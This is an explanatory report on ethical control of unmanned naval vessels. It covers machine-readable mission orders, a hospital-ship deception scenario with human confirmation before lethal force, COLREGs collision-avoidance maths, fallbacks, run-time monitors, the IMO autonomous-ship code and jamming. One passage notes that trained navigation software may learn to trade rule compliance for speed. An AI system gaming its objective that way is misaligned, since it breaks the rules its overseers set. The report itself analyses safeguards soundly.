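The second step is to check the orders for contradictions. Software turns the orders into statements in an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of the things a mission can contain and the relationships allowed between them. The project's Mission Execution Ontology covers missions, goals, constraints, outcomes, vehicles and vehicle features, and uses standards developed for data on the web. Each statement has three parts. For example, a line from the strait orders would read "Goal 1, has next on failure, Goal 3". The briefing *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman and Blais, 2020) shows part of a mission in this form.

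The ontology has rules about how these things fit together. A mission starts with exactly one goal, each outcome of a goal leads to at most one next goal, and a goal cannot lead back to itself. The most useful rule for a commanding officer connects the orders to a particular vehicle. Vehicle V may perform mission M only if

- for every goal g in M, V can carry out g, and
- for every constraint c on M, V can detect that it is about to break c.

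Suppose the officer requires the vessel to stay 500 metres from swimmers, but nothing aboard can detect a swimmer. Under this rule the orders are invalid for that vessel, so the officer learns before launch that it cannot follow a constraint that looks like a safeguard on paper.

A logical check can also find conflicts between goals and constraints. If the officer forbids all radio transmissions and also orders the vessel to report listed ships, the vessel cannot obey both. But the software will find this conflict only if somebody has recorded in the ontology that sending a report involves transmitting.

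Missing information is harder to find than a contradiction because the web standard behind the ontology treats an absent statement as unknown, not false. Leaving out a goal's failure branch does not by itself create a contradiction. To find such gaps, the project also queries the orders, for example to list every goal with its branches.

Brutzman and Blais say that a tactical or commanding officer should be able to review a mission and state that they understand and approve it. If the officer can't, the orders are probably badly defined. This is a sensible test, though an officer may approve orders they only think they understand.

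### Rehearsing the mission

The third step is to simulate the mission in the project's AUV Workbench, which covers underwater, surface and air vehicles and models how water acts on a vehicle as it moves and turns. Planners watch the mission run, correct the orders and run it again. One fault they look for is an endless loop, such as a search that continues until the vehicle finds something that is not there. Brutzman and colleagues list conditions that can end a loop, including a deadline, a maximum number of attempts, low power and an order from a person.

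Planners can also rehearse only the branches, by having a person enter an outcome for each goal to see what the vessel would do next. The strait orders allow 21 sequences of outcomes, which an officer could go through in an hour. One of them unexpectedly ends with the vessel stopped in the strait with a beacon on that would let anyone find it. This happens if the vessel loses track of its position during goal 2. It switches to goal 4, but the 200-metre constraint applies there too, so goal 4 ends at once in another exception.

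These orders are bad even though they contain no contradiction and every branch leads somewhere. The officer could correct them by removing the position constraint from goal 4 and having the vessel steer away from the coast by compass.

Checking every sequence of outcomes is practical only for short missions. If a mission has eight goals, each with three outcomes that all lead to the next goal, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences. With 20 goals there are about 3.5 billion. A computer can easily check each of the longer mission's 60 branches separately, but this may miss a problem that appears only after a particular series of failures.

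### The hospital ship

In the project's hardest scenario, enemy agents secretly board a hospital ship at anchor and attach devices that imitate a warship's electronic signals. They then leave and switch the devices on, hoping that a group of armed unmanned vehicles guarding the naval force will attack the hospital ship.

Brutzman and McGhee describe two versions of the defenders' orders. In the automatic version, an operator sets the signal strength that counts as a threat and activates the vehicles. The vehicles detect signals above that strength, move towards the source and attack, damaging or sinking the hospital ship. Brutzman and colleagues call this a war crime, though whether an honest mistake amounts to one is a separate legal question.

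The other version is the same until the vehicles have moved towards the source. They then classify the contact as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and compare the signals with other information. Before they can fire, a person must answer the question "Confirm In-Port Counterattack?" In the scenario the person refuses. The vehicles hold their fire, all defending forces receive an alert, and a search for the intruders begins.

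The comparison shows that the orders determine whether the same vehicles with the same weapons sink the ship. It does not separate the effect of the human decision from that of the classification step, because the safer orders add both. It also assumes that the person decides correctly, but people can make the wrong final decision, as the Patriot crews did when they shot down two allied aircraft.

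The value of the human check depends on what information the operator has. Suppose the software wrongly classifies a hospital ship as hostile one time in 20. If an operator with independent information, such as a view of the ship or a list of vessels in port, misses one in ten of those errors, a wrongful attack follows one time in 200. If the operator has only the software's classification and always accepts it, a wrongful attack still follows one time in 20.

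Requiring confirmation can delay the response to a real threat. Brutzman and colleagues cite the attack on the USS *Cole* in Yemen in 2000, in which al-Qaeda bombers approached in a small boat packed with explosives. They say the crew's rules of engagement, the orders on when and how they could use force, hindered the ship's response. Orders can make defenders too slow, as they reportedly did on the *Cole*, or too quick, as in the hospital ship example. A human check suits an anchorage where somebody can look at the target and a minute's delay is tolerable, but not the destroyer in Montgomery's invented scene.

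Brutzman and colleagues also allow a person to authorise critical steps towards lethal force in advance, which could undo the protection. If an officer authorised an attack on any source of warship signals above a set strength, the vehicles would sink the hospital ship even though a person had approved the use of force. In the scenario, the ship survives because somebody considers this particular target after the signals appear.

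### Three other scenarios and four levels

The remaining scenarios are easier, and each adds to the one before. Brutzman and colleagues use all four to derive a scale for deciding what a vehicle may do, much as a navy qualifies sailors for particular duties.

| Level | Scenario | What the vehicle is qualified to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Sailor overboard | Help save life close to its commander |
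| 2. Intermediate | Lifeboat | Help save life far from its commander |
| 3. Advanced | Pirate attack | Use lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with restraint |
| 4. Operational standard | Hospital ship | Use lifesaving or lethal force where an enemy may interfere or deceive |

When a sailor falls overboard, the vehicle goes to the best-known position, searches if necessary and tracks the sailor until the ship completes the rescue. The crew can order it away if it gets in the way, or take manual control.

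The lifeboat is over the horizon, so the officer also has to decide in advance what the vehicle should do if it loses contact. When fuel runs low, the vehicle makes a last effort to stay with the survivors by landing on the lifeboat, attaching itself or drifting nearby, and runs a beacon while its power lasts. The officer wrote this branch of the orders to put the survivors first, whereas a vehicle designed to protect itself would go home.

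In the pirate scenario, an armed vehicle goes to help a merchant ship under attack from small boats. It photographs the boats and sends its classification to a person, who must confirm it before any use of lethal force. The vehicle can then warn the pirates by loudspeaker, siren, flashing light, smoke and radio, and people can order a warning shot. If ammunition runs low during a fight, the vehicle may hold some in reserve or fight to the finish. Brutzman and colleagues don't say which option is right and leave the choice to the humans and the vehicle as a team.

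In this scenario, people have the least control over the vehicle if the communication link fails. The vehicle needs live confirmation to attack, but the scenario is meant to cover long missions when communication may be lost. If the pirates or the distance cut the link, the vehicle must either leave the merchant ship undefended or rely on permission given earlier, when the boats may have been doing something else.

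The four levels are a useful start, but they combine how much force a vehicle may use with how hostile its surroundings are, and a navy should assess these separately. The vessel in the strait is unarmed, which suggests level 2, yet an enemy may jam or deceive it, a threat that otherwise appears only at level 4. A grid with force on one axis and hostility on the other would describe such a vessel better than a single scale.

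### What consistent orders leave open

Brutzman and colleagues conclude that qualified robots can correctly follow human orders, which was the project's central question. For a vehicle to do what the officer wants, the orders must be consistent and express what the officer meant. The vehicle must also be able to carry out each goal and detect when it has succeeded, failed or come close to breaking a constraint. The logical check establishes only that the orders are consistent and that somebody has recorded the vehicle as able to follow them.

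Sensor error is the most obvious gap. If the vessel calculates that it is 2 miles outside foreign waters but is actually 3 miles closer to the coast, it is a mile inside them. The software finds no breach because it compares the limit with the calculated position. The constraint on position accuracy helps only if the vessel can detect that its estimate is poor.

The rule that a vehicle must be able to detect every constraint has the same weakness. An engineer may test the radar in calm water and record that it can detect fishing boats. The checking software then accepts this as fact, even for a patrol in heavy rain.

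The researchers' main answer is to keep people in the decision. Brutzman and Blais accept that machine learning can help classify contacts from noisy sensor data, if people apply it carefully, but they reject it for following rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Part of their case still stands even though machine learning has improved greatly since they wrote in 2020, because it concerns whether people can check a system as well as what the system can do. An officer can review 21 sequences of outcomes before launch, but cannot do the same with a neural network that chooses its next action from whatever its cameras show.

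A web page for the Naval Postgraduate School's project *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* also describes telling friend from foe as much simpler on the ocean than on land. This is plausible in open water, where there are few objects and most are large. It is less convincing in a strait full of fishing boats, and the project's own hospital ship scenario depends on a mistaken identification.

Unforeseen events are a separate problem. The project's diagrams have a general exception for unplanned failures, in which the vehicle halts and waits for orders. This covers many faults without anyone having to list them, but it works only if the vehicle detects that something has gone wrong. If the two sides agree a ceasefire on Wednesday, the vessel in the strait breaks no constraint by continuing its patrol. If a ferry capsizes a mile away, the vessel has no instruction to help and may not recognise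 what has happened.

Brutzman and colleagues make the people who write and approve the orders responsible for clear instructions, and do not claim that software can supply the judgement that such events call for. They propose to qualify vehicles through demanding scenarios before anyone relies on them. Some of these tests would try to provoke a vehicle into breaking its constraints, and each version of the hardware and software would need its own record. This is reasonable, but confidence then depends on a qualification process that was still a recommendation in 2020. The logical check is useful even without that process, because it can catch mistakes that tired people make, such as missing branches, conflicting instructions and limits that a vehicle cannot detect.

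The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* states a more ambitious long-term objective, which is to show that no technological limitation prevents people from applying the same kind of ethical constraints to robots as to human beings. That seems achievable for a written limit on where to sail or when to fire. It is much harder for an order such as avoiding unnecessary danger to civilians, which somebody has to interpret during the mission.

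### What the project demonstrated

The evidence from missions at sea is for an earlier form of the method. Phoenix and Aries both completed missions in open water, but their mission software had no ethical constraints. Their success supports using software to sequence a mission, and Aries also supports the claim that researchers can check every branch in a fixed set. The missions do not show that a vehicle will notice that it is about to breach a constraint and respond correctly.

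The newer work was in simulation. By 2020 the researchers had run an eight-phase version of the sailor overboard mission, in which people took part interactively. The simulation tests whether the right goal follows each outcome, but it cannot test whether a camera would find the sailor, because a person enters "success" instead of a sensor detecting it.

Brutzman and colleagues are inconsistent about how complete the other demonstrations were. They write that the four scenarios show the method to be logically sound and understandable to people, but also that all the missions still need demonstrations. They also left automatic testing of every choice in every mission to future work. In a one-page project summary from the following year, also called *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman and Blais (2021) say that the ontology's concepts had been demonstrated in tests and simulation,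 and that the project was still building towards field experiments.

A commanding officer could therefore reasonably use the method to find errors in a set of orders, but the demonstrations up to 2021 would not justify sending an armed vehicle out of contact on the basis of that method.

### The habit of detailed control

Orders that a machine can follow need a lot of detail, which may encourage the habit of over-instructing subordinates that armed forces have long tried to break. McGeehan recounts that in January 1941 Admiral King complained to his fleet about flag officers who told subordinates "how as well as what to do". King blamed seniors who feared that a subordinate's mistake would hurt their chances of promotion, staffs that took over other people's work, and officers at every level who had come to expect detailed instructions. He warned that war would leave no time for such instructions,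 and that subordinates were not learning to use their initiative.

Better communications have often made the habit worse. McGeehan quotes the historian Martin van Creveld on the Vietnam War. A company commander in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling above in a helicopter, with the brigade and division commanders higher up. Each wanted him to tune to their frequency and explain what was happening. McGeehan sees the same demand for information today, when watch officers may spend more time answering headquarters than running their own operations. He also blames round-the-clock news, intolerance of mistakes and a fear of missing out.

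McGeehan accepts that detailed control suits some machines, such as a bomb-disposal robot that needs constant direction. He objects to it for autonomous vehicles because it wastes their autonomy and depends on the communications link, which are the same objections Hepworth and colleagues raise.

A commander can use the Ethical Control method to leave decisions to the vessel or to control them closely. The strait orders specify in detail the goals, the limits and what to do when something goes wrong, but they let the vessel choose its course and speed. This is close to King's distinction between what and how. An anxious officer could use the same format to fix every turn or to require permission for every change of plan. Each request would need a working link, and a frigate that answered it would have to break radio silence.

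Adding constraints, even sensible ones, also makes a vessel more likely to abandon a patrol needlessly. Suppose each constraint has a 2% chance of triggering needlessly during a patrol, independently of the others. With five constraints, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. With 30, it is about 45%, so the vessel would needlessly abandon nearly half its patrols. If an officer adds a constraint after every mishap, the vessel may eventually complete so few patrols that it has little chance to break a rule.

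Machine-readable orders give a captain more time to think and to consult a lawyer, an engineer and the navigator, because the captain writes the branches in advance. A captain directing a vessel by radio has to decide while events unfold.

### If the controlling ship is lost

If the frigate sinks on Tuesday, the vessel in the strait will keep following the frigate's orders and arrive on Thursday at a rendezvous where no one is waiting. Losing its commander is more serious if the vessel is armed. Shephard reports that the US Navy has not disclosed what the vessel it sent with a carrier strike group carries. But the Navy's acting secretary, Hung Cao, invited listeners to "imagine having more guns out there".

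Navies decide in advance which officer takes over if the captain dies. An unmanned vehicle's orders need a similar arrangement. Brutzman and colleagues considered transferring supervision of the lifeboat mission to another cooperating ship and thought this seemed feasible, but did not set out a procedure. In the project's diagrams, the vehicle also checks whether another vehicle or ship has relieved it. This is enough when the controlling ship can arrange the handover, but not when that ship has already sunk.

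The vessel's main difficulty is that it cannot tell a sunken frigate from a silent one. Its orders could name a second ship and set a time after which the vessel may accept that ship's commands, for example 12 hours after a missed rendezvous. If the period is too short, a frigate that is only late may return to find another ship directing its vessel. If it is too long, the vessel may run out of fuel before anyone can help. The orders would also need to state whose commands prevail if both ships make contact.

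The new commander would need to know what the vessel's orders are, what it has done so far and which permissions it has. Brutzman and colleagues propose digital signatures to confirm who sent an order, and a record of orders that several ships could keep. A second ship with a copy of that record could take over without retrieving the lost captain's orders from the vessel.

Permission to use force should probably not pass automatically to the new commander. The lost captain gave it based on what was known on Monday, and the new commander may be working under different rules of engagement. It would be safer for the permission to expire when the vessel begins to take orders from another ship, or at a fixed time if no ship makes contact. A fixed end can also reduce the risk of the patrol itself. The strait vessel stops watching at six on Thursday morning whether or not the frigate survives, so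 its orders should include a second rendezvous where another ship will know to look.

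## Safe navigation and behaviour when something fails

The strait orders leave course and speed to the vessel's software, which for three days must also do other work that a crew would otherwise do. It must avoid other ships and shallow water, keep the engines running, and prevent the vessel's fuel and any weapons from hurting people who come near. When a fault is too serious to work around, it must bring the vessel to a harmless state. A crew does much of this without orders, because somebody smells smoke, hears a pump straining or spots a small unlit boat.

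### Avoiding a collision, step by step

A collision-avoidance program repeats five steps. It detects and tracks nearby objects using radar, cameras and the identification signals that larger ships broadcast. It predicts how close each one will come, and when. If that distance is too small, it decides which rule applies and then manoeuvres. Finally, it checks that the gap is opening as expected, because the other vessel may have turned as well.

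The COLREGs distinguish three encounters between engine-driven vessels that can see each other. Two vessels that meet head-on both turn to starboard (right). When two vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way, and the "stand-on" vessel keeps its course and speed. An overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one ahead. When fog prevents the vessels from seeing each other, neither is the stand-on vessel.

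The prediction step produces two figures, the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) and the distance at that point (DCPA). Let r be the other vessel's position relative to the unmanned vessel, and v its velocity minus the unmanned vessel's velocity. If both hold their course and speed,

TCPA = −(r · v)/|v|²

DCPA = |r + v × TCPA|.

To find r · v, multiply the two east components, multiply the two north components, and add the results.

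Suppose the unmanned vessel is heading north at 12 knots. A contact 6 nautical miles to the north and 1 mile to the east is heading south at 18 knots. With the east component first, r = (1, 6) and v = (0, −18) − (0, 12) = (0, −30). Then r · v = −180 and |v|² = 900, so TCPA is 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. By then the contact has moved 6 miles south relative to the vessel, to (1, 0), so it passes 1 mile away on the starboard side.

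Terms in the COLREGs such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, as *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) points out, so programmers have to choose thresholds. Software that reacts only to contacts that will pass within half a mile ignores this one, while software with a 2-mile threshold treats it as a collision risk. Because the two courses are opposite, the software with the 2-mile threshold will probably then apply the head-on rule and turn to starboard.

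An immediate 30-degree turn to starboard could make matters worse, because it takes the vessel just across the contact's path and cuts the closest approach from 1 mile to about a quarter of a mile. A 60-degree turn to starboard takes it well across and leaves about 1.5 miles. Turning 30 degrees to port leaves 2.2 miles, but only if the contact holds its course. If the contact's captain also sees a head-on meeting and turns 30 degrees to starboard, the gap falls to about 0.3 miles. An experienced officer might hold course and keep watching, or turn early and far enough for the other ship to notice. The choice depends on a guess about the other captain's intentions, which the formula leaves out.

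Small measurement errors also affect how close the contact will pass. If its real course is 5 degrees further west than the radar track shows, it will pass at about 0.7 miles. If the bearing is also wrong by 2 degrees, the passing distance can fall to just under half a mile.

*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that allows for errors in the estimated position and velocity of other vessels. When the time to a contact's closest approach and its distance at that point both fall below set thresholds, the planner works out every velocity that would lead to a collision if the contact held its course. It then widens this forbidden set to cover the largest expected errors. To comply with the COLREGs, it also limits which way the vessel may turn. From the remaining velocities,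 it picks the one closest to what the vessel would use in empty water. It covers shallow areas with circles and avoids them as if they were stationary ships. If no safe velocity remains, it commands the vessel to stop.

The method requires someone to state how large the errors can be, which makes the officer's question more precise. Its guarantee holds only while the errors stay within those bounds and the other vessels keep their course and speed. A ship also cannot stop instantly, so if the planner runs out of safe velocities, the ship may still hit something while it slows down. The circles that cover the shoals can also cover some deep water, which matters little in open sea but could close a narrow channel. Patil and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation. Half of them work for the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets and checks technical standards for ships.

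### Lookout and good seamanship

The COLREGs require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and any other suitable means. A program can fail at this first step by not detecting an object. A wooden fishing boat, for example, may return a weak radar echo and broadcast no identification signal. If the program does not detect the boat, it has no position or velocity to put into the formulas and cannot start the other four steps.

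A program can also detect every object and still misinterpret what it detects. A tug towing a barge appears on radar as two vessels, and a course between them may pass each at a comfortable distance but cross the tow cable. A sailor would notice that the two move together and look for the lights or shapes that identify a tow. Similar signals identify a boat whose fishing gear limits its movement, and an ordinary engine-driven vessel must keep out of its way.

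Good seamanship is even harder to write down because it includes knowing when to depart from the rules, which the COLREGs allow when necessary to avoid immediate danger. A stand-on vessel must at first hold its course, may act once it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not giving way, and must act when the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. A programmer has to turn "apparent" into a number of seconds or metres. A poorly chosen threshold can make the vessel turn just as the other ship begins its own turn, or wait too long to act.

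One approach in the 2025 review uses fuzzy logic, which replaces a sharp yes or no with degrees. It combines distance, speed and manoeuvrability into advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust". An operator can read this easily, but somebody still has to decide where one degree gives way to the next. Other researchers train software by trial and error to avoid collisions, and some include the COLREGs among its training objectives. An objective is weaker than a rule, because software rewarded for both speed and compliance may learn to sacrifice one for the other. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (November 2026) lists interpreting the COLREGs and turning them into algorithms as continuing challenges.

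People also break the rules. The 2025 review cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which COLREGs violations were the largest contributing factor. This is a fair argument for software that applies the rules without fatigue. But a study of collisions leaves out encounters in which a sailor prevented a collision by departing from the rules, so it cannot show that strict obedience would be safer overall.

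### Trials on the water

Rule-following software has worked in small trials. In *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026), two autonomous vessels met head-on ten times and crossed paths ten times without colliding or violating the rules. Each vessel's planner ran ten times a second and predicted what the other vessel would do. In the head-on encounter the paper describes, each planner had its vessel make half of the avoiding turn and predicted that the other would make the rest.

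One crossing shows why the repeated check matters. The stand-on vessel was stationary at first, so the give-way vessel planned to go straight ahead. Two seconds later the stand-on vessel had gathered speed, and the give-way vessel turned to starboard. The encounter was over within 15 seconds. A large ship responds far more slowly and could not rely on correcting a wrong prediction so late.

Both vessels also ran the same planner, so each had a better model of the other than it would have of a fishing boat in the strait. Twenty clean encounters are encouraging, but a planner that failed in one encounter out of ten would still have about a 12% chance of passing all of them. Marine Technology Magazine (2026) reports that the industry lacks a common benchmark for comparing autonomous navigation systems.

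An unmanned vessel's safety also depends on other people seeing it. In August 2024, a recreational motor boat ran over a 16-foot unmanned vessel that a US government agency was using to collect water samples on Lake Erie. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) puts the loss of the unmanned vessel at $186,000 and the damage to the boat at $100,000. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that no standard covered how easily others can perceive such vessels or how the vessels should avoid collisions, and it issued six recommendations. A small grey vessel low in the water can follow every rule and still be in danger from a fast boat whose driver does not see it. Lights and a radar reflector would help, though a navy that wants its vessel to stay hidden may be reluctant to fit them.

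### Engines, fire and fuel

Engineers on a crewed ship clean clogged filters, tighten leaking joints and restart pumps, but when nobody is aboard, a small fault can last until the vessel comes home. The US Congress worried about this early in the Navy's programme. Seapower's *Rigorous Systems Engineering Vital for Ensuring USV Reliability, Admiral Says* reports Rear Admiral Casey Moton's answer that the Navy would test hull, mechanical and electrical equipment on land as well as at sea. Running an engine unattended for weeks on land can show what breaks, but it does not fully reproduce salt, waves and constant motion.

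Spare equipment helps if the spares do not fail for the same reason. Suppose an engine fails on average once in 500 hours. The chance that it fails during a 72-hour patrol is 1 − e^(−72/500), or about 13%. If the vessel has two engines that fail independently and can get home on either, the chance of losing both is about 1.8%. If dirty fuel from a shared tank also stops both engines on 2% of patrols, the chance of losing all propulsion rises to about 3.8%. A third engine on the same tank would reduce that only to about 2.2%, so a second tank would be the better purchase.

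A vessel could also adjust its behaviour as its equipment deteriorates. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Manned and Unmanned Ships*, Searle proposes that a ship rate its own condition from 0 (no trust) to 4 (complete trust). Engineers first set a maximum rating for each piece of equipment based on its design, history and maintenance. During the voyage, signals such as vibration or sensor noise can lower that rating. The ship then combines the equipment ratings into one for each function, such as propulsion, and one for the whole vessel. The operator might widen the safety margins or withdraw the ship at a medium rating, and reduce its autonomy at a low one.

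This would suit the vessel in the strait if its software could make the changes itself, such as keeping 2 miles from other ships instead of 1 when its radar becomes noisy. Reducing autonomy does not help when the link is down, because nobody can take over. Searle's ratings for separate functions are more useful than a single rating for the whole ship, because a failing camera and a failing engine need different responses. He proposed them in 2019 as a starting point for development, not as a proven system.

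Fire is harder to handle without a crew. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* for cargo ships. The code excludes warships, but its fire provisions are a useful guide. Under the code, a fire in one compartment with no direct link to the ship's control should not cause a loss of control. If the compartment does have a direct link, the ship should stay under control or enter a safe state that its designers defined in advance. One device should detect the fire and an independent one should confirm it.

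Requiring two independent detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more fires. If each detector gives a false alarm on 1% of patrols, both will give one on only one patrol in 10,000. But if each misses 5% of real fires, a system that waits for both will miss nearly 10%. On an unmanned vessel, it may be better to take minor actions, such as closing a vent, after one alarm and wait for the second before shutting down the engine. With no crew aboard, the vessel can fill a burning engine room with extinguishing gas without first evacuating people. However, someone may have boarded, so the code calls for a warning aboard before and during the discharge.

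The code contains nothing about weapons. Moton said a human would always be involved in firing them, which suggests that a lost link should leave a weapon unable to fire. A sensible design would require both electrical power and a current permission to arm the weapon, so that a dead battery or a crashed program makes it safe.

Barrett (2026), in *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling*, reports that the destroyer USS *Chafee* refuelled Seahawk, the unmanned vessel that later deployed with a carrier strike group. To refuel at sea, an unmanned vessel must come close to a ship that its collision-avoidance software would normally avoid. Somebody has to relax that limit for the transfer and make sure it is restored afterwards.

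### Choosing a fallback

IMO's code separates small faults from serious ones using an "operational envelope", the conditions in which the whole ship can operate safely. If one camera fails and the radar can replace it, the ship is in a degraded state but still inside the envelope. If both fail in crowded water, the ship is outside the envelope and should enter a fallback state, which its designers have chosen and tested in advance. If it cannot stay in that state either, it follows a contingency plan.

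The code does not prescribe which fallback to use. Designers have to assess the risks of each one, and the ship's official record lists what triggers each fallback and the order in which the ship tries them. A naval vessel has five main fallback options.

| Response | What must still work | An example of when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Everything the next task needs | The radar has failed and fog is forming |
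| Loiter in a holding area | Engine, steering, navigation and collision avoidance | A fishing fleet has moved into the area |
| Return to a set place | The same equipment, and enough fuel | The trip would lead an enemy to a hidden frigate |
| Stop | Warning lights and, in shallow water, an anchor | The vessel is in a shipping lane |
| Scuttle, or sink the vessel deliberately | Valves or charges with their own power supply | Survivors from another ship may have climbed aboard |

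The vessel should respond differently to a lost link at different points in a trip. While a sailor is steering it out of harbour by remote control, a lost link should make it stop or hold its position. Once the frigate has gone silent as planned, the vessel should carry on. The orders therefore need to state when silence is normal. Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones, in *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, cite a European project on autonomous ships in which cyber-attacks or connectivity problems made up 43% of the causes in its loss scenarios. Analysts devised these scenarios, so the figure reflects where they expected trouble, not how often ships are lost this way. The vessel may also be unable to tell deliberate jamming from a broken aerial.

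A vessel that does need its link should wait before reacting to a lost link, because links often drop briefly. At 12 knots, it travels 2 nautical miles in a ten-minute wait. That is harmless in mid-ocean, but it would take the vessel in the strait to the edge of foreign waters.

A stopped vessel drifts, so stopping is not the safe default that it usually is for a car. If the vessel in the strait loses its engines 2 miles outside foreign waters and a 2-knot current is running towards the coast, it will drift into those waters in an hour. It also cannot keep out of the way of other vessels. Under the COLREGs, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights at night, one above the other, so that others keep clear. The system that switches on those lights needs a power supply that survives the fault. IMO's code also calls for anchoring gear that works remotely or automatically during a fallback,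 though an anchor is useful only where the water is shallow enough.

Loitering gives people time to restore the link or send help, but it uses up the fuel needed to return. If the vessel has fuel for 20 hours, needs 14 to reach the rendezvous and must keep 3 in reserve, it can loiter for 3 hours at most. After that it can no longer return, even if the original fault has cleared.

Scuttling is the only one of the five that nobody can undo, so it should require stronger evidence than the others. A single faulty flood sensor should never be enough to sink a vessel. The wreck may leak fuel, snag fishing nets or, in a shallow strait, obstruct other ships. If the aim is to keep equipment from an enemy, sinking it in 20 metres of water may achieve little, because divers can reach it.

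Under the code, a ship should have more than one independent fallback available at any time if its risks justify it. A jammed propeller would prevent both returning and loitering, so those two are not independent. In a better sequence, each fallback needs less working equipment than the one before. The vessel in the strait might return if it can, anchor if it cannot, and drift with its lights and a beacon on if there is no anchorage. The right sequence also changes along the route, so the officer should check it separately for the passage out, the patrol and the trip home.

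### Run-time monitors

All of this depends on the vessel detecting a problem in time. A run-time monitor is a simple, separately checked program that watches a complex one and switches to a safe action when the complex one is about to break a limit. It could provide the "exception" in the strait orders by sending the vessel to open water before it crosses a forbidden line.

"About to" needs a definition. For a forbidden line, the monitor has to act while the vessel still has room to turn away. It should switch at a distance

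d = s × t + m + e,

where s is the vessel's speed, t is the delay before it starts to respond, m is the distance it covers towards the line while turning, and e is the largest likely error in its position. At 12 knots, or about 6.2 metres per second, suppose the delay is 30 seconds, the turn takes 400 metres and the position could be wrong by 200 metres. The monitor must then act about 785 metres from the line. If the possible position error grows to 1,000 metres, the distance becomes about 1,600 metres. A monitor with the first figure fixed in its code would act too late.

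This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to prove that the complex program is always right. With a monitor, even a neural network can choose the course, as long as it stays within limits that a person can inspect. The evidence then has to cover the monitor, the sensors it uses and the safe action it switches to.

A monitor that relies on the navigation software's position shares its errors, so it should have its own source of information, such as a depth sounder whose readings it can compare with the chart. The safe action may also be unsafe at that moment, because turning away from the coast could put the vessel in front of a ferry. The vessel also needs an order of priority for when two limits conflict, which the officer should approve before launch. Avoiding a collision should normally come before staying out of foreign waters, because a collision could kill someone, whereas a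 government can apologise for an intrusion.

IMO's code calls for something much like a run-time monitor, though it does not use the term, since each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating in the conditions its designers intended. Any means of overriding the navigation system should be immediate, simple and independent of it. It should be independent because a crashed program cannot reliably carry out an order to switch itself off, and simple because people make mistakes when control changes hands. Palbar Misas and colleagues recall the crewed destroyer USS *John S. McCain*. Its crew thought they had lost steering, and they mishandled the controls during a transfer. The ship veered off course and collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and sailors died.

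### What the code for autonomous ships requires

The code requires every autonomous ship to have a human master, whatever its level of autonomy. The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times and should have the means to intervene when necessary. The master must be aboard if anyone else is, but can otherwise work from a remote operations centre. Several people may serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time, and each needs long enough to understand the situation before taking over. The navigation system may draw up or change a voyage plan, but the master should approve the plan before the system uses it.

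These provisions are a poor fit for a three-day silent patrol. The frigate's commanding officer can approve the plan and the fallbacks beforehand, as a master would, but cannot intervene once the link has gone. The code allows for lost connections, which may trigger a fallback, but only as exceptions to normal supervision. This reflects the direction of civilian shipping, where discussion has moved from fully unmanned ships towards a range of supervised and remotely supported operations, according to Kei (2026) in *MASS Momentum*.

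According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the committee decided that the code did not at this stage need separate provisions on delegating the master's duties. The master is therefore responsible for everything, with little guidance on which duties he or she may hand to a machine.

The code is voluntary for now. It took effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), and governments can try it out before a binding version replaces it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describes it as covering cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume). IMO also invites governments to apply it to smaller autonomous ships as far as practicable.

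IMO aims to adopt the binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. Before then, governments are to collect evidence from ships that use the voluntary code. The committee ran out of time to design that process in May and left it for its December 2026 session.

Even a binding version of the code would probably not apply to the vessel in the strait, because the present code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. A navy could still adopt the code's operational envelope, tested fallbacks and independent override, none of which is specific to cargo ships. It would have to write its own rules for weapons and for long periods without contact. The COLREGs do apply to warships, so the fishing boat in the strait is entitled to expect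 the same behaviour from a naval vessel as from any other.

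## Protection against jamming, deception, takeover and capture

A vehicle that performed perfectly in trials may still fail in war, because an enemy chooses when and how to interfere, while engines and cameras fail by chance. Suppose the vehicle's software makes a dangerous error in one set of conditions out of 10,000. In 300 ordinary trial runs, the navy has only about a 3% chance of seeing that error, but an enemy who discovers the weakness can create those conditions on every patrol.

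The officer's trust should therefore depend on both the vessel's record and who may be trying to interfere with it. Palbar Misas and colleagues consider completely secure maritime systems impractical and aim for resilience, meaning that essential operations continue safely during an attack. For the vessel in the strait, that could mean staying out of foreign waters even after losing its satellite position.

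### Jammed links

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a receiver uses, so that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so if the frigate is 12 miles from the vessel and an equally powerful jammer is 3 miles away, the noise arrives 16 times as strong as the frigate's signal. An aerial 100 times more sensitive towards the frigate than towards the jammer would make the frigate's signal about six times as strong as the noise.

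An operator with a live link would see the picture freeze or commands go unanswered, but an officer whose frigate is keeping radio silence would notice nothing unusual.

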